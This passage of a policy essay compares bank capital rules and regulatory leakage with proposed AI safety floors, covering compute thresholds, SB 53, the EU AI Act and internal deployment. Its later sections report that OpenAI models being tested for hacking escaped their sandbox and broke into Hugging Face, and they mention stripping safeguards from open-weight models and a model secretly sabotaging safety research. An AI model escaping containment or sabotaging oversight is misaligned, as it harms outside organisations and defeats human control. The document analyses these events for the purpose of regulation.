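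Some lending may also disappear instead of moving. In Lee and colleagues' Korean model, the higher requirement reduces bank loans by 21% and increases nonbank loans by 25% in the long run. If banks initially made $80 of every $100 of loans, they would lend $16.80 less and nonbanks would lend $5 more. The other $11.80 would no longer put anyone at risk, but borrowers would have to do without it. The model leaves out banking crises, so it cannot show whether total risk falls.

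*Financial Regulation in a Quantitative Model of the Modern Banking System* (Begenau and Landvoigt, 2021) estimates both sides of the comparison for the United States. In the model, commercial banks have insured deposits and face a capital requirement. Shadow banks own the same kinds of assets but have neither, so they can suffer runs, though the government sometimes rescues them. Households value the debt of both because they can use it almost like cash.

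A higher capital requirement for commercial banks affects shadow banks in two opposing ways. It reduces the supply of bank deposits, so households accept a lower return on shadow banks' debt, which encourages shadow banks to borrow more. But it also reduces the advantage commercial banks get from deposit insurance. Shadow banks then face less pressure to match the high returns on commercial banks' shares, so they have less reason to take risks.

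The encouragement to borrow is the stronger effect, so shadow banks become larger and riskier. When the requirement doubles from 10% to 20%, their share of all bank and shadow bank debt rises by 6.9%, which would take a share of one third to about 36%. But commercial banks fail so much less often that the system as a whole becomes safer. The best requirement is about 16%, and any increase up to 30% is better than staying at 10%.

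Moving to 16% raises welfare by only 0.054%, so the model gives little reason to prefer 16% to a nearby figure. The model also assumes that both kinds of bank own the same assets, whereas in Germany nonbanks gained market share among riskier borrowers but not among the safest. Begenau and Landvoigt count only lenders funded by short-term debt that investors can refuse to renew, so the results do not apply directly to most private credit funds.

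Begenau and Landvoigt also simulate the years after 2008, when the commercial banks' requirement rises from 8% to 11%. That change alone increases the shadow banks' share of debt by about one percentage point. But their share falls by about 10 percentage points overall, because investors learn that runs can happen and the government becomes less likely to rescue shadow banks. If this is roughly right, regulators can do more about fragile nonbanks by making rescues less likely than by lowering requirements for banks. However, a government that has rescued one group of nonbanks will find it difficult to convince investors that it won't do so again.

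Leakage may also lower the quality of loans. In *Shadow Banking and Regulation*, Meh and Moran (2025) model banks that can sell their loans to shadow banks. In their model, these banks check borrowers less carefully because a bank that plans to sell a loan has less to lose if it goes bad. The more short-term money the shadow banks can raise, the more they pay for loans and the less checking the banks do. In the formula above, this would raise the expected loss at nonbanks and so reduce the leakage a regulator should accept.

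### Whether countries should have the same rules

The argument so far rests on the assumption that a requirement should apply equally in every country, but economists disagree about this. A common rule prevents countries from undercutting one another, but it may suit some of them badly.

Giovanni Dell'Ariccia and Robert Marquez, whose earlier model showed that competing regulators set lower standards than a central one would, examined this conflict in 2006. A common regulator can raise standards, but it has to choose one standard for countries with different needs. A country therefore gains most from joining others that resemble it, and may prefer to stay out if its banking system is very different from theirs.

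Countries have good reasons to set different requirements. *The fundamental principles of financial regulation* notes that booms in credit and property prices happen at different times in different countries, so a requirement that rises in booms must differ too. Taxpayers in each country also pay for rescuing its banks, and a finance minister who may have to find the money will want control over the rules. For these reasons, the paper argues for giving more power to the country where a bank lends and less to the bank's home country, even if banks then compete on somewhat less equal terms.

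Viral Acharya warned in 2003 that equal capital requirements can do harm if governments treat failing banks differently. Suppose two countries both require 8% capital, but only one usually rescues its banks. Banks in that country can take more risk because they expect to be rescued, and they reduce the profits of their more careful rivals abroad. The stricter government may then feel pressure to become more lenient. Japan's policy of letting no bank fail raised the same problem in 1988.

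Alan Morrison and Lucy White pointed out in 2009 that regulators also differ in skill. If countries set their own rules and banks can move freely, the best banks choose the country with the best regulator, because its approval reassures investors. Countries with weaker regulators are left with the other banks. A common rule protects those countries from losing their best banks, but it tends to hold every country to a standard that suits the weakest regulator.

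The Basel standard avoids some of these problems because it is only a minimum. A skilled regulator, or one facing a property boom, can require more than 8%, as Britain did before 2008. But this does not answer Acharya's objection, because two banks with the same capital ratio face different pressure to be careful if only one expects a rescue.

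## Whom a binding AI safety floor would cover, and who would fall outside it

An AI safety floor would make every covered developer take certain precautions, whatever its rivals did. American law does not yet require this. California requires large developers to publish and follow their own safety plans, and New York will do the same from January 2027. Members of Congress have proposed three stronger bills, none of which is law.

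Lawmakers mostly decide which developers to cover by how much computation they use in training and how much money they earn. Both tests leave out smaller developers. Training also keeps getting more efficient, so an ability that once required a model above the computation threshold can later appear in a model below it.

### What a floor could require

Most proposals would require developers to test a frontier model (one of the most capable of its time) for dangerous abilities, protect it from theft and report serious incidents. Stricter proposals would also require someone outside the company to review the model before release. These requirements would all add to the developer's safety cost, mainly by delaying releases.

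Testing is the hardest part to turn into a minimum standard. A supervisor can check whether a bank's capital ratio is above 8%, but no test gives a comparable number for a model's safety. Scholefield, Martin and Barten (2025), in *International Agreements on AI Safety*, a review of treaty proposals, note that rewording a test can greatly change a model's score. They also quote a warning from the British government's AI Security Institute, which tests models itself, that evaluations cannot yet certify a system as safe.

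Even a clear test result can be hard for a regulator to use. A model that fails a test of biological knowledge probably cannot help anyone make a weapon, but one that passes may still be little use to a beginner in a laboratory. Righetti, whose work Scholefield and colleagues discuss, suggests a randomized trial in which some non-experts have the model's help and others do not. A regulator could act on the result with more confidence, but the trial would delay a release much longer than a written test would.

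The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) points out that a requirement for review before release would bind only as far as the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the US agency responsible, had the staff to keep up with every release. The paper counts roughly five frontier developers and suggests that the government could assess so few itself, perhaps faster and more independently than private assessors could.

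### Duties to disclose and duties to meet a standard

California's SB 53 applies its main duties to large frontier developers. Each must write, publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risk, according to AGORA's copy of the law, *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025). The law defines catastrophic risk as the risk that a model contributes to a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes over $1 billion of damage. The framework must describe how the developer tests for dangerous abilities, decides on precautions and secures its models, but the developer decides how much risk is acceptable.

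A banking rule of this kind would let each bank choose its own capital ratio, publish it and face a penalty for missing it. A bank that chose 12% and held 11% would break the rule, while one that chose and held 3% would comply. The rule would not protect careful banks from careless ones, and it would give every bank a reason to choose a low ratio. Under SB 53, a developer can also weaken its framework if it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days.

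Disclosure still has some value because customers and journalists can compare the frameworks, and a developer that weakens one has to explain itself in public. SB 53 also sets a true minimum for reporting. A developer must tell the state about a critical safety incident within 15 days and alert the authorities within 24 hours if lives are in immediate danger. Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law?* describes the approach as starting with transparency to build evidence for later regulation, which is reasonable when nobody knows the right standard.

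But disclosure does not solve the problem in the payoff table for two countries. A developer that spends an extra three months on testing still loses those months to a rival that commits to less in its published framework. In September, Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026), Consumer Reports, the Future of Life Institute and other groups told Senate leaders that transparency would keep falling short unless the government set binding standards.

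New York's RAISE Act now largely follows California's law. It also gives New York's financial regulator broad power to write and enforce rules (law firm Davis Wright Tremaine, *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers*, 2026). New York could therefore make its requirements more specific without a new law.

The European Union's AI Act comes closer to a floor. Providers of general-purpose models with “systemic risk” must evaluate and secure those models, assess and reduce the risks, and report serious incidents. The duty to reduce risk applies even to a provider that promised nothing. But the Act does not say how much risk may remain, so two providers could exercise quite different levels of caution and both comply.

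*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares the three American bills as they stood on December 4. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations of advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones.

| Rule | Status in early December 2026 | Main requirement | Who decides what is safe enough |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | In force | Evaluate the model and reduce its risks | The provider, under a general legal duty |
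| California SB 53 | In force | Publish a framework and follow it | The developer |
| New York RAISE Act | Takes effect January 1, 2027 | Publish a framework and follow it | The developer, subject to any rules the state regulator writes |
| FRONTIER Act, revised | Proposed | Assessment by independent verifiers | No binding federal standard |
| MONITOR Act | Proposed | Approval before release | The regulator |
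| SAFE AI Act | Discussion draft | Testing by government evaluators inside the company | The government |

The SAFE AI Act most resembles the Basel minimum, because models would have to meet government standards. It would also let CAISI limit how fast a company's models gain new capabilities and require human oversight of AI research. In *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026), an announcement by Congresswoman Sara Jacobs' office, the sponsors call the act “a floor – not a ceiling”, meaning that states could require more. Most of its measures would not take effect for 18 months, which Hashim and colleagues consider the act's biggest problem.

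The MONITOR Act could have much the same effect if the regulator refused approval on consistent grounds. If the regulator judged each model separately, developers would not know in advance what they had to do, and a careful company could not be sure that its rivals would be held to the same standard.

The July text of the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), which has since changed, shows how hard it is to leave the standard to someone else. It would have licensed private verifiers to judge whether the largest developers kept catastrophic risk acceptable, meaning that a model's expected benefits outweighed that risk. Each verifier would have proposed its own tests, so two of them could have reached different verdicts on the same model, much as banks' internal models gave different risk estimates for the same borrowers. If developers could choose their verifier, lenient verifiers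 would have won business.

### Where lawmakers draw the line

Regulators measure training compute by counting operations, such as adding or multiplying two numbers. Scholefield and colleagues describe a compute threshold as an "initial filter" for models that may be risky, because models trained with more compute tend to be more capable. A developer also knows roughly how much compute it will use before training starts, and large amounts require specialized chips that few companies make.

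The EU presumes systemic risk when a model's training uses more than 10²⁵ operations, though a provider can contest this and the European Commission can designate a model below that threshold. California and New York set theirs ten times higher, at 10²⁶. Most of California's duties apply only if the developer and its affiliates had revenue above $500 million in the previous year. Smaller frontier developers there must still report incidents and publish basic information about each new model.

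FRONTIER's July text used the same compute threshold but also considered AI spending. A "large" developer was one with revenue above $50 million and AI spending of at least $1 billion over three years. For a "very large" developer, the thresholds were $5 billion in revenue and $10 billion in AI spending. Only "very large" developers had to undergo the verifiers' assessments.

These tests would treat three invented developers quite differently:

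| Developer | Compute for its largest model | Revenue last year | AI spending over three years | EU AI Act | California SB 53 | FRONTIER Act, July text |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Established company | 10²⁷ | $20 billion | $50 billion | Systemic-risk duties | Main duties | Very large |
| Startup without a product | 2 × 10²⁶ | None | $3 billion | Systemic-risk duties, if it offers the model in the EU | Basic duties | Neither large nor very large |
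| Efficient newcomer | 5 × 10²⁵ | $2 billion | $2 billion | Systemic-risk duties | Not covered | Not covered |

A real example of such a startup is Safe Superintelligence, a company led by the OpenAI cofounder Ilya Sutskever that had a great deal of money but no revenue. *The best AI bill Congress hasn't introduced yet*, an essay on a federal proposal, notes that a revenue test would exempt it. A June draft of a related federal bill would have excluded such companies because even its basic category required revenue above $50 million, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*. Revenue measures whether a company can afford to comply, but it is a poor guide to what the company's models can do.

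Because SB 53's revenue test includes affiliates' revenue, a large company cannot escape it by moving its models into a subsidiary, as banks once moved loans into conduits. But the law counts only companies under common control, so a startup could take billions from a minority investor without that investor's revenue counting toward the test.

Lobbying has also shaped who is covered. In 2025 the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee added a $100 million revenue threshold to SB 53 to avoid burdening startups. The legislature later raised the threshold to $500 million and dropped a plan to require independent audits from 2030. In a later analysis, the committee attributed such changes to opponents' concerns.

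A rule can cover many companies and still be weak. In October 2026, a draft federal bill written by Anthropic drew criticism for both its breadth and its weakness. It would have applied from 10²⁵ operations. 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026) reports that the technology investor David Sacks objected that this threshold would eventually cover most of Silicon Valley. In *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, Hashim (2026) complained that the draft was much weaker than the FRONTIER Act and might make it legally harder to stop a dangerous release.

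### How an ability ends up below the threshold

Better training methods let later developers match an earlier model with less computation. If the compute needed for a given ability falls threefold a year, an ability that first required 10²⁶ operations needs

10²⁶ ÷ 3² ≈ 1.1 × 10²⁵

two years later. It is then far below California's threshold and almost below the EU's.

Threefold is close to the best-known measurement. Anson Ho and colleagues estimated in 2024 that the compute a language model needs to reach a given level of performance had halved about every eight months between 2012 and 2023, or 2.8-fold a year. Their range was wide, from five months to fourteen:

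| Fall in compute needed | Compute needed after one year | Compute needed after two years |
|---|---|---|
| 1.8-fold a year (halving every 14 months) | 5.5 × 10²⁵ | 3.0 × 10²⁵ |
| Threefold a year | 3.3 × 10²⁵ | 1.1 × 10²⁵ |
| 5.3-fold a year (halving every 5 months) | 1.9 × 10²⁵ | 3.6 × 10²⁴ |

The estimate is based on how well models predict text, but the ability to plan a cyberattack may not become easier to produce at the same rate. Its data also end in 2023, and progress may well have sped up since.

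The price of using a model has fallen much faster than this. Epoch AI, a research group, estimated in September 2026 that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score was falling about 13-fold a year. That figure reflects cheaper chips and competition between sellers as well as smaller models, and it concerns running a model, not training it. Using it in the formula above would suggest that the ability needed only 6 × 10²³ operations after two years, about a twentieth of what the threefold estimate gives.

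A regulator could lower the threshold each year to keep pace. Scholefield and colleagues cite one proposal to revise it as often as every couple of months. Under SB 53, a state department recommends changes once a year, and the legislature decides whether to adopt them. The July FRONTIER text required the regulator to consider efficiency gains but allowed it only to raise the threshold. This would have addressed Sacks's worry that cheaper computing brings ever more companies above a fixed threshold, but not the problem of models below the threshold gaining dangerous abilities.

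Small developers can also start from someone else's open-weight model, whose parameters anyone can download and run. Suppose a company downloads one that took 2 × 10²⁶ operations to train, then uses another 10²³ operations of training to remove its safeguards. The result is about as capable as the original, but the company has added only 0.05% to the computation.

Under guidelines the European Commission published in July 2025, a company that modifies a model generally takes on a provider's duties only if it uses more than a third of the original compute, which in this case would be about 6.7 × 10²⁵ operations. California counts later fine-tuning toward a model's total, so a developer cannot stay below the threshold by splitting its training into stages. But California's law defines a frontier developer by the compute that the developer itself has used or intends to use. The company in the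 example therefore seems to fall outside both sets of rules, although the original developer keeps its duties.

Some of a model's ability comes from the computation it uses after training, while working on a task. A model with a 2% chance of finding a way into a computer system on each attempt has about an 87% chance (1 − 0.98¹⁰⁰) of succeeding at least once in 100 attempts, if the attempts are independent and it can recognize success. SB 53's threshold counts none of that computation. Whether thresholds should count it is still disputed, partly because a developer cannot know in advance how much its customers will use.

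### Leakage and ordinary diffusion

Most of these changes would happen without any regulation. Developers look for efficient training methods because computation is expensive, and small companies build on existing models to save money. The resulting spread of abilities is diffusion, and leakage is only the additional spread that a rule causes. If ten models below the threshold would have had a dangerous ability by 2028 without the rule, and fourteen would have it with the rule, leakage accounts for four of them.

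Repealing the rule would prevent the four but not the ten. A government worried about the ten would need a lower threshold or some way to defend against the models.

Evidence of leakage would have to come from changes in behavior that efficiency cannot explain, such as an unusual number of models just below the European threshold of 10²⁵ operations or the American one of 10²⁶. If developers that sell in Europe clustered just under 10²⁵ and others did not, the European rule would be the likely cause. There has been little to measure so far because SB 53 took effect only in January 2026, there are few frontier developers, and companies often keep their training compute secret. Researchers do not yet have AI data comparable to the British records of 132 changes in banks' capital requirements.

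The incentives suggest that leakage from today's disclosure rules is small, at least among the leading companies. A developer that planned to use 10²⁷ operations would have to cut its compute by nine tenths to get below California's threshold. If efficiency improves threefold a year, that cut would put its model about two years behind, which would hurt the developer far more than publishing a framework.

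By contrast, a developer just above the line could cut its compute from 1.2 × 10²⁶ to 10²⁶, which would set it back about two months. It might accept that delay to avoid a three-month binding review, but not to avoid writing a report. A binding floor would therefore probably cause more leakage than present rules do, mostly from middle-sized developers. Some customers would also turn to uncovered rivals if covered companies had to release later or refuse more requests, just as borrowers turned to nonbanks.

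How much this matters depends on how far behind those rivals are. Epoch AI estimated in October 2025 that the best open-weight models were about three months behind the best models overall. That estimate is more than a year old, and it does not measure how far behind developers outside the perimeter are, because many leading open-weight models come from large companies that may themselves be above a threshold.

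If the best models use ten times the threshold and efficiency triples each year, a developer that trains its own models just below the threshold could match them in roughly two years. Across Ho and colleagues' range of efficiency estimates, the lag is 1.4 to 3.9 years. Copying is faster, because a company that starts from an open-weight model, or trains a small model on a larger one's answers, does not have to wait for training methods to improve.

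### The case for leaving smaller developers out

The simplest defense of a threshold is that compliance has fixed costs. If testing, audits and paperwork cost $5 million a year, they take 1% of revenue at a company with $500 million in sales and half at one with $10 million. Most small developers make models that pose no catastrophic risk, so covering them would make the public little safer and would reduce competition.

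Reviewers' time is limited too. Suppose each developer releases six models a year and each review takes one team six weeks. Reviewing five developers' models would take about four teams, and reviewing fifty developers' would take nearly forty. A regulator that covered every developer but had too few experts would examine the most dangerous models less thoroughly.

New dangers are also likely to appear first at the largest developers. If a new ability requires the most computation anyone has used, only a few companies can develop it. Rules for those companies would give the government early warning and some time to prepare before others caught up. The California legislature relied on this reasoning when it chose to avoid “burdening smaller companies behind the frontier”.

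Whether this is enough depends on the kind of danger. In cybersecurity, defenders can use the newest models to find and fix flaws before weaker models can exploit them, so a model two years behind may be much less dangerous. But a model that can guide a beginner through making a biological weapon remains just as dangerous after better models appear, unless governments have used the time to improve vaccines or control the materials. SB 53 acknowledges that models from smaller companies may one day pose catastrophic risks and require further legislation.

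Many treaty proposals therefore set much lower thresholds. Those that Scholefield and colleagues review range from 10²¹ to 10²⁵ operations. A threshold of 10²¹ is 100,000 times lower than California's and would cover many harmless models. Regulators could reduce that burden by using compute only to decide which models to test, and requiring the costly precautions only for those found to have dangerous abilities. *Beyond FLOPs* (2026) lists other ways to tell models apart, including benchmark results, numbers of users and intended uses. But regulators can observe most of these only after the developer has trained the model, too late for precautions that must apply during training.

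## How AI activity could move to other countries or other deployment channels

A safety rule can cover every large developer and still miss some of what they do. Developers might train models in another country, keep products out of a market with strict rules, or use a model inside the company before releasing it. Companies have sometimes delayed products in Europe, mainly because of privacy law, but there is little evidence that any has moved its training to avoid a safety rule. Internal use has already caused harm. In July 2026, OpenAI models still under evaluation broke into another company's systems, and California's law did not require OpenAI to report it.

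### What can move and what holds it in place

If a safety rule applies only to models trained in a country, developers who train elsewhere can undercut those it covers, as foreign branches undercut British-regulated banks before 2008. A rule that applies to models sold in the country is harder to avoid, though a developer can still stop selling there.

| What could move | What holds it in place | Rule based on place of training | Rule based on place of sale |
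|---|---|---|---|
| The company's headquarters | Staff, investors, home government | Still applies if training stays | Still applies |
| The training run | Chips, power, export controls | Stops applying | Still applies |
| The servers that answer users | Data-center capacity, privacy law | Still applies | Still applies |
| Users' access to the model | Revenue from those users | Still applies | Stops applying if the developer withdraws |

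A company gains little under either kind of rule by moving its headquarters, but companies do move for other reasons. Manus, a startup whose software carries out tasks for its users, moved from China to Singapore in 2025. Its most likely motive was easier access to American investors and technology.

A training run is easier to relocate than a bank's lending business. A lender needs to know local borrowers, but engineers can supervise training from a distance and copy the finished model to any country. The main limits on moving it are the supply of advanced chips and the electricity to run them. The United States restricts exports of the best chips, and those restrictions have moved some training to other countries. The Financial Times reported in November 2025 that the Chinese companies Alibaba and ByteDance were training models in Southeast Asia, where they could use American chips they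 could not get at home.

So training can move in response to a rule. But the export controls denied these companies something they needed, whereas a minimum safety standard would only raise their costs. If training abroad adds 10% to the cost of a $1 billion run, moving is worthwhile only if it saves more than $100 million in safety costs.

Servers can also be far from users. A message takes roughly a tenth of a second to travel from Paris to Virginia and back, and a model usually takes longer than that to write its answer. In 2025 OpenAI announced plans for data centers in Abu Dhabi and in Narvik, Norway. Cheap hydropower is a more likely reason for choosing Narvik than lax regulation, since Norway adopts most of the EU's single-market law. The Abu Dhabi project needed American permission to import chips, which gave the US government some control over it.

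United Nations University's *The AI Governance Arbitrage* suggests that developers who find safety audits too burdensome might move to countries with fewer rules. It gives no example of a developer that has done so, and the idea remains conjecture.

### The territorial reach of the EU AI Act

The European Union mostly based its AI Act on place of sale. Article 2 covers any provider that makes a general-purpose model available on the European market, wherever the provider has its offices. The Act reaches further for AI systems, the products that people build with models, because it can apply to a system outside the EU if someone uses its output inside the EU.

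| Invented case | Does the Act apply? |
|---|---|
| A Californian company trains a model in Texas, runs it in Virginia and sells access in France | Yes |
| A recruiter in New York uses an AI system to rank applicants for an employer in Madrid | Yes, because the employer uses the output in the EU |
| A company trains a model in France and sells it only in Brazil | Probably not, unless the company also uses it in the EU |

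A developer that sells in Europe gains nothing under the EU AI Act by training elsewhere. New York's RAISE Act considers both where a model is developed and where it is used. According to *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (Kwon and Casper, 2026), it covers models "developed, deployed, or operating in whole or in part" in the state.

The Act's practical reach depends on enforcement. The European Commission's AI Office, which oversees general-purpose models, gained its enforcement powers on August 2, 2026. *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) reports that the office's evaluation unit had 36 staff. The Commission can fine a provider up to 3% of its worldwide revenue or €15 million, whichever is more, and can order a model off the market. These powers matter much less to a foreign developer that publishes a model for free and has no offices or assets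 in Europe than to a company with many European customers.

### Products withheld from Europe and models imported from China

Companies respond to European rules by holding products back. *Delays to Frontier AI in the EU and UK*, a study by the research organization GovAI, covers 375 model releases by Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic between June 2018 and May 2026. It compares when each model became available in the United States, the EU and Britain.

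| | EU | Britain |
|---|---|---|
| All releases delayed or withheld | 11% | 7% |
| Meta's releases delayed or withheld | about 26% | about 15% |
| Delay in getting the highest-ranked model of the time | 71 days in one case, for the web version only | None |

GovAI counted 68 delays and non-releases and tentatively attributed 56 of them mainly to regulation. The usual cause was data protection law, especially as it applies to training on personal data. GovAI found no strong evidence that the AI Act had caused any of them. This is only weak evidence of how companies will respond to the Act, because the Commission could not enforce the Act's rules for general-purpose models until after the period the data cover.

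Britain and the EU have similar data protection laws, so the difference between the two places probably reflects how regulators apply those laws. GovAI suggests that EU regulators enforced the rules more aggressively and took longer to explain what they meant for language models.

The delays in Europe affected some widely used products. In April 2025 Meta released its Llama 4 models everywhere except Europe, according to TechRepublic's *EU AI Rules Delay Tech Rollouts*. Meta's chatbots for WhatsApp, Messenger and Instagram had reached the EU 18 months after they launched in the United States. Apple held back its AI features because of uncertainty about a European competition law, not a safety law.

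CEPA, a think tank, reports that many European policymakers suspect the companies of delaying products to make a political point, while the companies say they are being prudent. GovAI's data fit the companies' explanation somewhat better. Delays became rarer over time, and GovAI found none among publicly released models in the first five months of 2026, even though companies trying to discredit the AI Act would have had good reason to continue them.

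The developer's home government can also cut off access. GovAI reports that US export controls led Anthropic to withdraw its widely available Fable model and a version of Mythos that it had offered only to selected organizations. US security policy may now limit European access to the best models more than European regulation does.

Withholding a product from the EU protects people there from only some kinds of harm. Europeans are safer without a chatbot that misuses personal data, but if a model can help someone attack a computer network, an attacker in another country can still use it against a European target. A rule that persuades a developer to leave the EU market may therefore do very little to reduce catastrophic risks.

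Customers may also turn to foreign models. Chinese companies publish many of the strongest open-weight models, and businesses elsewhere have adopted them. Airbnb's chief executive, Brian Chesky, said in October 2025 that the company's customer service agent relied heavily on Alibaba's Qwen, which he described as good, fast and cheap. If a binding floor delayed American models or raised their prices, it would presumably send more business to models like Qwen. Airbnb's decision is not evidence of this, because quality and price are enough to explain it.

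### Whether a large market exports its rules

Lancieri, Edelson and Bechtold analyze AI regulation as a game between governments and companies. A government first decides whether to regulate. If it does, each company chooses to comply or evade. The government can then step up enforcement or tolerate the evasion, and a company that finds the rules too costly can leave the market.

Suppose a developer has worldwide revenue of $20 billion and earns a profit of $500 million in Europe before any safety costs. Complying with European rules would cost $200 million a year, and the maximum fine is 3% of revenue, or $600 million:

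| Choice | Yearly profit from Europe, $ million |
|---|---|
| Comply | 500 − 200 = 300 |
| Evade, with a 20% chance of the maximum fine | 500 − 0.2 × 600 = 380 |
| Evade, with a 50% chance of the maximum fine | 500 − 0.5 × 600 = 200 |
| Withdraw | 0 |

The developer's best choice is to comply if the chance of being fined is above one third. It withdraws only if every way of staying would lose money. The example leaves out damage to the company's reputation and the Commission's power to order the model off the market, both of which make evasion less attractive.

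Lancieri and colleagues expect governments to compete for AI investment, and companies to play governments off against each other. They suggest that President Trump's January 2025 order, which rescinded earlier safety measures, might encourage companies to move operations to the United States. This is conjecture too, and most leading Western developers were already based there. The full article, *AI regulation* (Lancieri, 2025), argues that countries with similar interests may form clubs with common rules, although national rivalries will work against them.

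Others argue that a large market can export its rules, which the legal scholar Anu Bradford named the "Brussels effect". If making separate versions of a product costs too much, a company may follow the strictest major market's rules everywhere, as Apple did when it switched to USB-C chargers worldwide after the EU required them. Lancieri and colleagues doubt that this will happen with AI, because Meta and Apple have shown they are willing to delay products in Europe instead.

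Which argument is right may depend on the precaution. Removing dangerous material from training data or protecting a model against theft affects every user's version, so a European requirement to do either would have effects worldwide. But a developer can filter answers or delay release in Europe alone. If a European review took three months, the developer could still release the model in the United States immediately. The delay, which may be the largest part of the burden of safety rules, would then apply only in Europe.

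Europe has already had some influence on what American developers do at home. Herbosch (2026) notes in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* that OpenAI told the AI Office about the July 2026 incident, even though it began in the company's own internal tests. In October the office asked leading developers around the world about their security, including how they contain their models.

### Use inside the developer before release

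A rule that applies where a model is sold has little effect while the developer uses the model only internally. Yet a company's internal models may be its most dangerous. Kwon and Casper note that developers often remove safeguards for internal research so that a model will comply with any request. Developers may also let models change the company's code or start new training runs.

In the July 2026 incident, OpenAI was testing its models' hacking ability with their usual filters turned off. The models escaped their test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models and data. Hugging Face detected and stopped the intrusion days before OpenAI connected it to its own tests, according to KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*. OpenAI said the model chiefly responsible was an internal one it had never released. An AI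 model can therefore harm outsiders before anyone can buy or download it.

California's SB 53 partly covers internal use. Large developers must explain how they manage catastrophic risk from that use and send the state confidential summaries every quarter. They must also review their risk assessments before using a model "extensively" internally, but the law does not define that word. The duty to report incidents is narrower. KQED reports that it covers only incidents that kill or injure someone or cause catastrophic harm, and that the law excludes the kind of safety evaluation OpenAI was running.

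Pistillo (2025) writes in *Internal deployment in the AI Act* that whether the EU AI Act covers internal use "remains an open question". The case for coverage is that the Act applies when a provider puts a system into service for its own use. If the provider builds a model into such a system, the Act's introductory text treats the model as being on the market. Kwon and Casper add that the Act's exemption for scientific research is narrow and should not protect a company that uses AI to develop commercial products.

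The EU AI Act may not cover a developer's internal use of a model, for two main reasons. First, the Act excludes research and testing before a model reaches the market, and the duties for the riskiest models begin only once it does, as The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki* points out. Second, the definition of putting a system into service refers to a provider's own use "in the Union", so even on a broad reading, a developer that used a model only in San Francisco might avoid that part of the Act. Location could therefore matter more for internal use than for sales.

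The exclusion for testing does not cover tests in real-world conditions, but MLex (2026) reports that it is unclear how this applies when a model escapes from a test meant to be isolated. Herbosch argues that the Act required OpenAI to report the July incident but might not require a report of a future one.

The AI Office has begun to test the limits of its powers. After the incident at Hugging Face and similar ones involving an Anthropic model, both companies voluntarily handed over documents. The office found the documents insufficient and sent formal requests, according to Constantin (2026) in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*, which cites Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026).

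General law may still apply where AI law does not. *California sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack* (The Straits Times, 2026) reports that California sued OpenAI on November 16, alleging that the company had endangered the public. OpenAI replied that the case targeted a problem faced by every major AI lab. A lawsuit can punish a careless developer and deter others, but it does not set a minimum standard that developers must meet beforehand.

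OpenAI has asked California to extend SB 53 to models in training or evaluation (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*). Developers would have to monitor these models for conduct that could break through another organization's security and expose its confidential information. This would cover an incident like the one in July, but not necessarily other dangers, such as a model secretly sabotaging its developer's safety research.

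A binding floor could make internal use of models more common. Suppose a review delays a model's release by three months, and the model makes its developer's researchers 20% more productive. Using it internally during those 90 days would give the developer the equivalent of 18 extra days of research. The company would lose sales but not this benefit, so it may keep some models internal for longer. This is an inference from incentives, and developers also use models before release when no law makes them wait. Pistillo notes, for example, that OpenAI had GPT-4 internally for six months before its public release.

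A developer's internal models most closely resemble bank conduits, whose risk banks kept outside their capital calculations. A rule based on release similarly leaves out internal models, even though the developer controls them. However, banks created many conduits partly to save capital, while developers have to test models internally under any sensible rule. The July incident therefore revealed a gap in what the rules cover rather than activity moving to avoid them.

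### Open release of weights

Current rules usually still apply to a developer that publishes a model's weights, but they have little effect on what others do with the model. The EU AI Act exempts many AI systems released under open-source licenses, but the provider of a general-purpose model with systemic risk must still meet its main duties. SB 53 likewise applies to a large developer whether it sells access or publishes the weights.

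These duties work mainly before release. If someone later discovers that the model has a dangerous ability, the Commission can order the provider to withdraw it, but copies that people have already downloaded would certainly remain in use. Those people can also remove the model's safeguards, usually without taking on a developer's duties. How often these copies would lead to catastrophic harm is still conjecture.

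A strict floor could increase or reduce the open release of model weights. Covered developers might stop publishing weights because they could not fix a problem after release, which would reduce the risk from their own models. Their former users might then download models from developers the rules don't cover. The total risk would fall only if the replacement models were less capable or had better safeguards.

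Publishing a model's weights resembles selling a loan outright, because someone outside the regulated firm gets the asset and may not be subject to the same rules. But the developer keeps its model and any number of people can have copies, whereas a sold loan leaves the bank and has only one set of owners at a time. The buyer of a bad loan also bears the loss, while someone who misuses a model usually harms other people.

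### Resellers and products built on a model

Many people use a model without dealing with its developer. Cloud companies such as Amazon sell access to other companies' models, and software companies build products on them. Under the EU's AI Act, a company that only resells a model has few duties, and the original provider remains responsible for the model. The law firm Freshfields explains that the Act's rules for importers and distributors apply to AI systems but not to general-purpose models.

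EU rules for AI models are harder to apply when the original provider has stayed out of Europe. Meta's license for Llama 4 did not let European companies use the models directly, but it let Europeans use products that other companies had built on them. Under the European Commission's 2025 guidelines, if a developer has clearly excluded the EU, a company that builds the model into a product and sells it there counts as the model's provider. This makes the company legally responsible for the model, but the company may know little about how the developer trained it and may be unable to change it.

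California's law places its duties on whoever trains the model, so it usually doesn't cover a software company that builds on someone else's model. The developer must still assess the model, but may not know which tools a product will give the model. For example, a model that is safe as a chatbot may be more dangerous in a product that can send emails and make payments. The developer may also know less about the users.

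An AI developer that sells through a reseller is one step removed from the user, much as a bank that lends to a private credit fund instead of directly to a company is one step removed from the borrower. But the fund's investors absorb losses before the bank does, and a reseller may not provide any similar protection. Developers have ordinary commercial reasons to use resellers, and the idea that they might do so to avoid safety rules is conjecture.

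### Military and national security use

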